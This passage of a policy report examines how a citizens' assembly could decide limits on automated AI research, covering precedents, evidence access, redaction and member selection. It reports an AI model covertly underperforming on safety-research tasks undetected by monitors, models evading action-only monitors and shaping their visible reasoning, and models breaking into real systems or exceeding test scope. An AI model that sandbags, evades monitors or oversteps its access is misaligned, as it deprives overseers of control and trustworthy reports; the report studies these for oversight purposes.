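The recommendation to scale down nuclear power has fared worse. A later national electricity plan called for two large new nuclear plants. In January 2026, the energy ministry said it would analyze public opinion surveys before deciding whether to build them, the Asia Business Daily reported. Moon could immediately carry out the decision to finish two particular reactors, but a gradual reduction depended on later governments that had made no commitment to it.

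### Editing human embryos

Genome editing lets scientists change DNA at a chosen place. If they edit an embryo that becomes a child, that child's descendants can inherit the change. Britain, like most countries, bans this use of editing.

In September 2022, a jury of 21 people spent four days discussing whether a UK government should ever consider allowing human embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. All of them had a genetic condition themselves or in their family, because the organizers wanted the views of people who might be offered the treatment. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) explains that the organizers advertised through patient groups, received 95 eligible applications, and chose among them using quotas and random numbers.

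Members heard from specialists on the science, law and policy, and then from people who disagreed about the ethics. They voted 17 to 4 that the government should consider changing the law. They also wrote 15 recommendations, including free access through the National Health Service, no discrimination against people who refuse, and use only where there are no alternatives. They ruled out enhancement. Some members could not support embryo editing while disabled people faced so much inequality.

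The organizers had told members to assume that editing would one day work perfectly, with no unintended changes to DNA. This let members concentrate on ethics, but it means their vote does not show how much physical risk they would accept.

The independent *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* (Curato, Parry and van Dijk, 2023) found that jurors had diverse views but unequal influence. Some jurors from ethnic minorities kept raising unequal access to health care, which got little attention in small-group discussions, but they eventually persuaded the jury to make equity part of every recommendation. The report also identified time as the main source of pressure. The evaluators disclosed that one of them was helping to lead a global assembly on the same subject.

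An Australian jury had considered genome editing more broadly the year before. Its 23 members met in Canberra in June 2021, questioned seven experts and discussed what conditions might make human genome editing acceptable. A federal research fund paid for the project. According to the organizers' report, *Genome editing formulating an Australian community response*, most members were cautiously optimistic. They wanted regulation, fair access and more research, and thought society should consider inherited changes only at some later stage. The organizers noted that these views largely matched what expert committees had said. Members may have reached them through their own reasoning or adopted them from the experts.

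Neither jury could change the law, and the Australian organizers wrote that their jury's conclusions should not be decisive. According to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* (Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2023), no country clearly allowed inherited genome editing in March 2023. The one partial exception is mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small part of a mother's DNA with a donor's. Australia legalized it after the jury met. Most jury members had cautiously supported it, but they had not discussed it in detail, so there is little reason to credit the jury with the change.

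### Mostly yes, with conditions

| Exercise | Verdict | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| GM Nation's small groups, 2003 | Not yet: more trials and firm regulation first | Rejected two crops and approved one with conditions |
| US forum on human enhancement, 2008 | Continue, with better oversight | Had no duty to respond |
| South Australian jury on nuclear waste, 2016 | Two-thirds said no under any circumstances | Kept the debate open, then dropped the plan |
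| Shin-Gori, 2017 | Finish both reactors, but reduce nuclear power over time | Finished the reactors; later planned new ones |
| Australian jury on genome editing, 2021 | Acceptable with conditions; more caution about inherited changes | Had no duty to respond |
| UK jury on embryo editing, 2022 | 17 to 4 for considering a change in the law, with conditions | Had no duty to respond |

Only one of these groups rejected a technology outright. This supports the guess, based on existing forums about AI, that an assembly would allow automated AI research under conditions. But a divided group can easily agree on conditional approval, especially if members can leave the hard decisions to someone else. The UK jury asked for "a clear framework" to identify which conditions justify editing, which someone would still have to write. Its rule that editing should be available only when there are no alternatives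 is much more useful, because a doctor could apply it to a patient.

A call for "strong oversight" of automated AI research would be as vague as the framework, because most developers could say they already had it.

### Does a yes-or-no question work better?

The Korean panel got the clearest response because it had the clearest question. Everyone knew what finishing the reactors meant, so the government could not accept the recommendation and then quietly do something else. Deliberations with broader mandates in Britain and the United States produced long lists of concerns that officials could easily praise and ignore.

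However, Korea had other advantages besides the wording. The government had promised to accept the result, had stopped the work, and had to decide soon because the delay was expensive. In *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, Shin and Lee (2021) compare two Korean deliberations on nuclear policy and argue that such processes work better when participants have good reason to expect the government to accept the outcome. An open question with a firm promise might have worked as well, but none of these cases combined the two.

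The wording of the question probably had more effect on what members could say. Members needed only one acceptable case to agree that there are "any circumstances" in which a government should consider changing a law, and a government can consider a change without making it. The Australian members considering genome editing were asked for conditions, which made a flat refusal awkward. South Australia's question included the words "if any", which allowed refusal, and two-thirds of the jury refused.

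A yes-or-no question can also hide what people want. If the Korean survey had asked only about the two reactors, the result would have looked like an endorsement of nuclear power. For automated AI research, organizers could ask whether lawmakers should adopt a specific rule, such as a 90-day wait between models, and then ask what changes would lead members to support or oppose it.

### Did people judge the technology or the people in charge?

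Distrust comes up in most of these cases. GM Nation's report described "widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies", and many people suspected that ministers had already made up their minds. The American panels were hopeful about enhancement but unanimously concerned about regulation. The South Australian jury also gave lack of trust as one of its main objections.

Citizens raised concerns about the facts as well as about the authorities. The South Australian jury doubted that the plan made economic sense, and in the survey after GM Nation, 85% of people thought that scientists did not yet know enough about the long-term health effects of GM food. None of the evaluations measured how many votes each kind of concern changed.

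The two are also hard to separate. A juror can't check that a waste store will stay sealed for thousands of years, so whether it is safe depends partly on who will look after it. Distrust probably matters most when members have to rely on institutions for both the facts and the safeguards, as they would with automated AI research, where developers run most of the checks on their own systems.

Distrust can also stop a mini-public from hearing everyone. When another Korean committee consulted the public on storing spent fuel at the Wolseong nuclear plant, civic groups in Ulsan boycotted the whole process. Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee* quotes the committee denying that its work was distorted or unfair. Even if the committee was right, it could not replace the testimony of the groups that stayed away. An assembly on AI would face the same problem if either developers or their strongest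 critics refused to take part.

### How automated AI research differs

The Shin-Gori panel could argue about two specific reactors on a known site, which the nuclear regulator had approved the year before. AI systems that help to build their successors run inside private companies, and outsiders see only what those companies allow. Anthropic could redact METR's best evidence, so citizens might well be judging work that even their expert witnesses could not describe freely.

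AI research would also change while citizens were discussing it. South Korea avoided this problem by suspending construction of two reactors during its deliberation. If METR's time horizon for AI models kept doubling every four months, it would grow by about 68% during a three-month deliberation. A government could tell one developer to pause, but that developer's competitors abroad would continue. The Korean company lost money while it waited, but it did not risk a competitor finishing the reactors first.

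Witnesses in Korea could draw on the record of 24 reactors that supplied about a third of the country's electricity. The American forum on human enhancement is a better comparison for AI research, because its members had to rely on forecasts and stories about the future. Their average score on six factual questions rose from 4 before the forum to 5.3 after it. They also formed firm opinions about devices that did not exist, and nobody can check whether those opinions were sound. An assembly on AI research would have more evidence, since some of the automation already exists, but it would still have to imagine full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

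The nearest precedent is inherited genome editing. As with automated AI research, a mistake could pass from one generation to the next and might be impossible to undo. Sick people are waiting for the benefits of both technologies, and both are vulnerable to anyone who ignores the rules. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited human embryos. Three children were born from the embryos he edited, and although China imprisoned him, it could not reverse the edits.

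The regulation of embryo research also shows that limits on research can be easy to check. In 2016 the British regulator allowed the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit human embryos, provided that it did not implant them or let them develop for more than 14 days. An inspector can count the days, and an embryo in a laboratory dish is easy to distinguish from a pregnancy.

The similarity between embryo editing and AI ends at the boundary between research and use. An edited embryo cannot do anything in its dish, but an AI system can act while developers are still training and testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised the company's infrastructure. Banning the public release of such a system would therefore not contain it in the way that banning implantation contains an edited embryo.

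Britain had banned heritable genome editing before the jury met, so delay left the ban in place. By contrast, AI developers already automate much of their research, and the practice keeps spreading while an assembly deliberates. He Jiankui's experiment put three children and their descendants at risk, but losing control of an AI system that builds its own successors could endanger everyone.

The UK jury's assumption of perfect accuracy would not work for AI either. The jury's organizers could set safety aside because regulators would require evidence of it before any patients were treated. An assembly on automated AI research could not assume that people will stay in control, because its members would have to decide how much risk of losing control is acceptable.

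## What would members need to know, and would they be told?

To decide how much risk of losing control of AI is acceptable, members would need to know how much AI research is already automated and how much faster that makes progress. They would also need to know how reliably people can check the work, what has gone wrong in testing, and what would be lost through a delay. Nobody has measured those losses, but developers hold most of the other evidence.

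| What members need to know | Who holds the evidence | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the research AI does | Developers, in code records, agent logs and staff surveys | Headline figures, but not the records |
| How much faster progress is | Developers, plus METR in Anthropic's case | An estimate, without most of the best evidence for it |
| How reliably people can check the work | Developers, with some outside testing | General findings, but not specific weaknesses |
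| What went wrong in testing | Developers and government testers | Written accounts of the incidents they found |
| What a delay would cost | Nobody in full; developers know their own losses | Forecasts |

### Two versions of the same report

The figures a company publishes can be accurate and still give members a poor basis for a decision. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and cited a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests. An assembly with only the company's report might have reached the same conclusion by relying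 on the survey.

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it left out this doubt, which members would need to know about if a limit took effect when research speed doubled.

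Members would also need to know the qualifications to METR's own November estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure for all developers' models was lower, at 1.4 times, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was more confident that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

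The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized it as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Members who had followed the news would probably arrive believing this broader claim.

### How well can people check the work?

Developers monitor their AI agents, often by having other AI models read the agents' actions and written reasoning. Members probably most need to know how well this works, because a limit on automation is largely a limit on how far the work may go beyond what humans can oversee.

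Withheld evidence has also mattered here. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three reviewers had the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, not because its safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

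Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review and did neither. The public therefore knows that the examples exist and which conclusion they support, so members could discount the company's public claims about monitoring without seeing the examples themselves. But the review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own document, so even they may not have seen all the evidence.

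Checking is also getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of this weakening came faster than the institute had anticipated. A briefing that was fair in the spring could by the end of the year overstate how well humans can oversee AI systems.

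Monitors can also miss work that is merely bad. In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as capabilities research, but about 10% on matched tasks framed as safety research. The model did not disclose the difference, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks that raised such doubts, like teaching models to evade monitors.

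This finding matters for the proposed wait between models. Much of the case for waiting is that safety researchers could use the time, and AI now does part of their work. If AI does that part worse without anyone noticing, a 90-day wait would improve safety less than members would assume.

### What went wrong, and what waiting costs

Members could read a good deal about past incidents, but mostly in accounts written by the companies responsible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

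Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Only while assembling material for METR did staff notice that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and this discovery led them to the fourth case. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. Most companies would attempt a much less thorough search, but no person could read 9.2 million transcripts, so members would have to rely on an AI system's review of its own family of models. The fourth case also suggests that preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal problems before the outsiders have read anything.

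An independent tester gives the public a second account. The UK institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute published its report in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. Members given the 9-in-43 figure would also need to be told that it does not measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

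Lack of knowledge is a bigger problem than secrecy when estimating the losses from delay. Developers know how a pause affects their revenue and how many machines it leaves idle, and OpenAI has published some figures on idle machines. But estimates of lost cures are forecasts about research that hasn't happened. Companies have an interest in making these losses sound large, so members would also need to hear from medical researchers and patients.

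### How far experts disagree

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

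These forecasts do not describe quite the same event. Erdil's 20% covers only outcomes reached through an intelligence explosion, and it allows a year longer. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though an assembly might recommend one. Organizers should therefore ask every forecaster the same questions about the same dates, both with and without a limit.

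Organizers would do better to show each expert's estimate separately, with the main reason for it and the evidence that would change the expert's mind. Averaging the estimates would hide the disagreement. If half the experts said 10% and half said 70%, the average would be 40%, which none of them believes. Organizers should also avoid implying that two well-known forecasters mark the limits of expert opinion.

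Members could still be unsure which expert to believe. It can help to ask them how likely the event would have to be before they supported a limit. Suppose one member would accept a 90-day wait if there were at least a 10% chance that AI could replace the best researchers within two years. That member would vote the same way whether the forecast was 20% or 60%, and so wouldn't need to decide which was right. A member who required 40% would have to judge between the forecasts, or support a rule with a trigger, a measurable condition that must be met before the limit applies.

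This method has not been tried on automated AI research, and some people will find it hard to name a percentage. But uncertainty alone need not stop them from forming a view. Most members of the American forum on human enhancement began with no opinion on whether the benefits would exceed the risks, and nearly all of them had one by the end.

### Evaluators as witnesses

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly employee-level access to a developer's systems. Such an evaluator could tell members things that the company's own witnesses might not. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access to a team like METR's, which would verify Anthropic's safety practices and report incidents. He compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

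In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to give up the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The November assessment gives some support to the concern about staffing, since the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks studying one of the world's largest AI developers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

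METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. METR also has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

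Only an embedded evaluator could tell members, as a witness, whether the secret evidence makes the danger look greater or smaller than the public evidence does. But members would be relying on the evaluator's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is not good enough, even for scientists. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, thinks outsiders should have to trust only that evaluators are not lying, and should be able to draw their own conclusions from the evidence. Most members could not do that with a technical report, but they could listen to an independent scientist who had read the evidence and disagreed with the evaluator. This is possible only if evaluators publish the evidence.

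### Opposing experts and the power to summon

Panels of opposing experts have a good record in mini-publics. The South Korean citizens' panel on the Shin-Gori reactors read one chapter by supporters and one by opponents, and Deliberative Polls routinely have competing experts answer the same questions. The method works best when both sides can see the same facts, which they can't on the pace of AI research. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. A second expert could help a lot with such evidence, but only with the same access as the evaluator, so organizers should ask developers to give a critic that access. Whoever picks the critic can also tilt the result.

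Members could also choose witnesses themselves, in case the organizers overlook something, but those witnesses could decline, and requests for information may achieve little. In November, for example, the British House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. On December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused, writing that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

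Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day. He accepted the case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by December 11, and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. If a committee of elected politicians can't get the document by asking, a citizens' assembly is unlikely to. A legislature that commissioned an assembly could promise to use its legal powers to obtain documents for the members, ideally in the assembly's mandate, before anyone knows which documents will be difficult to get.

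### What juries show about closed sessions

An assembly could follow the model of Byrne's second request, with members hearing confidential evidence in private and agreeing not to repeat it. Courts already trust randomly chosen citizens in this way. A federal grand jury in the United States has 16 to 23 members, who decide whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime. It can demand documents and testimony, and its members must keep the proceedings secret.

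A grand jury is also a worrying model because its members normally hear only the prosecutor's case, with no judge or defense lawyer in the room, and they usually approve the charges. Members of an assembly could be just as dependent on an AI company if it were the only party presenting secret evidence. After a grand jury approves charges, the accused can still contest them at trial, but an assembly's recommendation on AI research might not get a second test.

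Trial juries are a better guide. Judges sometimes close a courtroom to protect trade secrets, but lawyers for both sides know the evidence and can challenge it in front of the jury. In the United States, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge allow the government to replace classified material with a summary, provided that the defendant can still mount substantially the same defense. An assembly could have a retired judge compare a developer's summary with the original and reject the summary if it left out something that might change a member's vote.

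Even if closed sessions were fair, the public could not check the reasons for a recommendation, and a large assembly would have more people who might leak than any jury. To reduce both problems, a group of perhaps 12 members, drawn by lot, could hear the secret evidence with an evaluator and a critic present. The group would then tell the other members only whether the evidence had made them more or less willing to accept a limit. The others would have to take their word for it, but they would be trusting people with no stake in the company.

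### Details that are dangerous to share

Secrecy can do more than protect profits. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the information could speed up other developers. That reason is convenient for a company with competitors, but it could also be true, and an assembly that wanted to slow automated research probably wouldn't want to publish information that could accelerate it.

The case for secrecy is stronger for flaws in safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges simple ways to disable some of the company's monitoring. The company left them out of the public version to keep them out of search results and training data, where future models might learn them.

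Members rarely need such details to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Jurors can decide whether a bank was careless without learning the combination to its safe. Members need to know how much agent activity the monitors cover, how often they miss something serious, how long a flaw stayed open and who confirmed the repair, but not how to get past a monitor.

Rates and summaries don't always convey how bad something is, though. METR's reviewers changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring because of particular examples. Members who heard only that monitoring "has gaps" might imagine problems much milder or much worse than the real ones. An evaluator could describe how serious an example was without explaining how to repeat it, and a closed session could cover the few examples that can't be described this way.

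Even full disclosure would leave some of members' questions unanswered. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Members should know whether information is missing from their briefing because someone withheld it or because nobody has it, since only withheld information is a reason to demand documents.

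### A 60-hour program

An assembly with 60 hours, or five weekends of two six-hour days, would have more than twice as long as the members in Snohomish County. It could divide the time like this:

| Hours | Subject | How members would spend the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | How developers build a model | Watch an agent carry out a small research task, then try to check its work |
| 8 | How much AI does, and how much faster progress is | Question a developer, an evaluator and a critic of the measurements |
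| 8 | Oversight and incidents | Study two cases in detail, including one that an independent tester reported |
| 6 | Forecasts | Hear forecasters question one another, then name the probabilities that would change a vote |
| 8 | The costs of waiting and of not waiting | Hear from patients, medical researchers, safety researchers and people who study foreign competitors |
| 6 | Members' own witnesses | Recall earlier witnesses or invite new ones |
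| 4 | Confidential evidence | A small group hears it and reports back |
| 14 | Choosing limits | Compare specific rules, draft recommendations and vote |

About half of each learning session should be discussion in small groups, since people who only receive information change their opinions little. The early exercise in checking an agent's work would probably teach members more about human oversight than a lecture would. For background reading, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains in plain language what monitoring is for and states that many of the techniques are new and poorly understood. The last weekend should begin with an update, because a new model could easily appear during the program.

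Sixty hours would not be enough to teach the mathematics of training, the details of chip supply or the law in more than one country. Members could manage without most of that if they were choosing between rules that specialists had already drafted. Organizers would also have to leave out military uses, copyright and most of the debate about jobs. Jobs would be the hardest to exclude, because faster AI research would lead to other work being automated sooner, and the Swiss assembly chose retraining as a subject when it was free to choose. An hour on jobs within the session on costs would be a reasonable compromise, though members who came mainly to talk about their work might well think it too little.

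## Who could steer the result?

An interested party could steer an assembly on automated AI research toward the result it wants, which is known as capture, at three stages. Months before the assembly meets, someone pays for it and writes its question. During a 60-hour program, whoever runs it decides who speaks, in what order and for how long. After the last session, someone drafts the report.

### The sponsor and the question

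Sponsors can frame a deliberation to suit a narrow political or economic agenda. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) mention this worry only briefly in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* because it is so familiar, then turn to less familiar objections.

A sponsor who wants a weak result can get one without biasing anything, by giving the deliberation too little time or money. The organizers of Britain's GM debate had to fight for more of both.

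The sponsor can steer the result more precisely through the question. The UK embryo jury had to assume that editing would work perfectly. Telling members to assume that people will stay in control of AI would similarly settle the main dispute before the first session. "How can our country keep its lead in AI safely?" takes the lead for granted, and "How long should developers pause?" leaves no room to answer that they shouldn't.

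### Invitations and the lottery

Organizers usually invite thousands of people at random, then use a lottery with quotas to choose the members from those who accept.

Typically, 2% to 5% of people invited to an assembly accept. If organizers send 10,000 invitations and 4% accept, they have 400 volunteers for an assembly of 100, so the average volunteer has a one-in-four chance of a seat.

Even a perfectly random sample of 100 people is only a rough likeness of the public. If half the public holds some view, the margin of error for the share of members who hold it is:

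1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.098

A random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% level of confidence. About 37% of such samples (0.99¹⁰⁰) would include nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

A quota can reserve a seat for that group, but one of its members must volunteer to fill it. About 100 of the 10,000 invitations would reach the group. If each recipient has a 1% chance of accepting, there is again a 37% chance that nobody does.

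Quotas also make volunteers' chances unequal. Suppose 240 of the 400 volunteers are graduates, but the quota gives them only 35 seats. Each graduate then has about a 15% chance of a seat, and each of the other 160 volunteers has about a 41% chance.

Finding any panel that satisfies six or seven sets of quotas is hard. Older software filled the seats one at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found that one widely used program of this kind gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. In a pool of 1,727 people competing for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4%, but the person least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03%.

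Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, builds a collection of complete panels that each satisfy every quota. It sets each panel's probability of being picked so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection gets as high a chance as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. A random draw then picks one panel. In the pool of 1,727, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. The Sortition Foundation, a British nonprofit that recruits assemblies, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021.

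The method can also make a draw hard to rig. For an assembly in Michigan, organizers reduced the lottery to 1,000 possible panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits live from lottery machines. Each volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

### Who says yes

Even a fair lottery can underrepresent a group if too few of its members volunteer. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organizers invited everyone in 30,000 households, or about 60,000 eligible people, and 1,715 of them volunteered. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that only four of the volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change. That group's share of the population entitled it to 6.5 of the 110 seats, so it would have been underrepresented even if all four had served.

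Organizers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to volunteers from groups that rarely accept invitations. If people like you accept 1% of invitations and people like your neighbor accept 4%, you would get four times your neighbor's chance in the lottery. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues estimated such rates by comparing the volunteers with a large European survey. Highly educated, older and urban people were among the more likely to accept. But the correction only covers traits measured in both the volunteers and the population.

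Interest and trust are rarely among those traits. A 22-year-old non-graduate who gives up five weekends to discuss AI probably differs from one who throws the invitation away, although both fit the same quota. In a large Austrian field experiment, *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) found that participants differed from the population in their locus of control, or how far people believe they control what happens to them. People who distrust the government may also ignore the invitation because they assume the government has already decided. An assembly deciding whom to trust with AI would badly need to hear from them.

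Quotas for other traits did little to fix this in one simulation. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) drew simulated panels of 40 from 1,151 British survey respondents. With quotas for seven demographic traits, organizers would have had to replace nearly four members of the average panel to match the respondents' level of climate concern. Simple random draws did just as well, and adding quotas for party support barely helped. A quota for climate concern itself cut the number to between one and two. The simulation measured imbalance that arises by chance, and a real pool of volunteers would probably be less representative of the public to begin with.

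So an assembly on automated AI research should probably have a quota for views on AI. A British panel on energy use offers some precedent, as its organizers selected members by climate concern and political views. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), which describes the panel, notes that organizers have seldom selected members by political views.

Filling such a quota could be difficult. In the AP-NORC survey, 8% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly, so they would get eight of every 100 seats. About 800 of the 10,000 invitations would reach them. If they accepted at the usual rate of 4%, there would be 32 volunteers, but if only 1% accepted, there would be eight, and all of them would have to serve. People who want to improve their chances of being selected can also lie about their opinions more easily than about their age.

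Payment should help to widen the pool. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports a survey about Austria's Good Council, an assembly on wealth inequality, in which money mattered most to people who were unemployed, less interested in politics or less knowledgeable about the subject. Organizers also have to keep those people from dropping out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports that dropout rates differed between groups across 25 American and Canadian assemblies, which upset quotas that organizers had met at the start. Well-chosen reserve members can fill the gaps.

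Mistakes in choosing a mini-public's members would make its conclusions easy for opponents to attack. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,308 people, found that involving a mini-public made a decision seem more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its membership substantially reduced this gain.

### Witnesses, moderators and drafters

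Organizers can tilt the evidence without excluding anyone. They might invite three confident developers and one nervous critic, or schedule the critic last, when panelists are tired. Disputes over fairness can also leave a panel with less evidence, as happened in Ulsan when civic groups staged a boycott. The host can also have an interest in the result, as EPFL did when the Swiss assembly it hosted proposed funding for AI research.

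Moderators decide which remarks to pursue. A concern can get lost unintentionally, as unequal access to health care nearly did on the UK embryo jury. In an assembly on AI research, concerns about jobs could get lost if a moderator treated them as off topic.

The rule for passing recommendations can matter as much as the wording. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that organizers often pass on only recommendations that more than 75% of members support. South Korea's 59.5% vote to finish the reactors and South Australia's two-thirds vote against the nuclear waste plan would both have failed under that rule. A high threshold favors whatever would happen without a recommendation, which for automated AI research would be further automation.

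High thresholds may also encourage vague drafting. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of the policies that mini-publics proposed had more than 90% support. Members may have persuaded one another, or they may have removed the points they disagreed on from the proposals. Organizers should set the threshold before anyone knows how the members lean, and publish the votes on proposals that failed.

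Lobbying and publicity are harder to control, because assembly members go home between weekend sessions. They will see advertisements and news stories, and campaigners may contact them if their names are public. Trial judges can order jurors to avoid coverage of a case for a few days, but no organizer could realistically ask members to avoid all news about AI for several months.

### Can members see through it?

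There is some evidence that mini-publics can resist being steered. Kyi and colleagues cite earlier research in which elites found it hard to manipulate mini-publics through framing, and in which members working together recognized such attempts. The South Korean panel on the reactors and the South Australian jury fit this pattern, since both voted against policies their governments were pursuing.

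But both groups heard from well-informed people on each side who could explain what was wrong with the other's case. Critics of automated AI research often can't do this because developers hold most of the evidence. Members can probably spot a slanted argument more easily than a missing fact, so their resistance to framing offers little protection if a developer leaves something out.

### Companies as sponsors

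AI developers would be unusually powerful sponsors. They own the evidence, have paid for earlier forums and could gain or lose billions of dollars from a limit. Those forums mostly discussed how products should behave, so they posed little risk to the companies' commercial plans.

It isn't obvious which result a developer would want, since some might oppose any limit and others might welcome one that their competitors would find harder to meet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. If Anthropic paid for an assembly, critics could call the result capture whether the assembly endorsed or rejected a waiting period between models.

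Money can also influence the experts. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who are there because governments require them. Karpf objects, and compares the evaluators instead with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on Enron. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much to apply for them eventually. The argument is speculative, but it applies to any witness who might want a job at a developer, which could include many of the best-qualified. Organizers should ask witnesses to declare their employers, funders and recent job offers. The rule should also cover campaigners for a pause, whose donors may want a particular result.

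Landemore sees the danger but still wants to use the companies' reach, and proposes that they begin with a quick global consultation through their own AI models. The United Nations would later convene an assembly to guarantee that the process "does not end as one owned by them". But by then the companies' models would already have shaped the draft that later participants started from.

Kyi and colleagues suggest keeping companies more separate from the running of assemblies on the use of personal data. A company could request an assembly and send someone to present its case, but an independent body such as a regulator would run it. The same arrangement would suit assemblies on automated AI research, with developers as witnesses and a legislature paying. Hutton Ferris and Kniess put the cost of a consensus conference at £30,000 to £100,000. A large assembly would cost much more, but a national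 government could afford one without a company's help.

### AI tools in the assembly

Organizers could use AI to brief assembly members, moderate their discussions or summarize what they said. The tools would probably come from companies that the assembly might decide to restrict.

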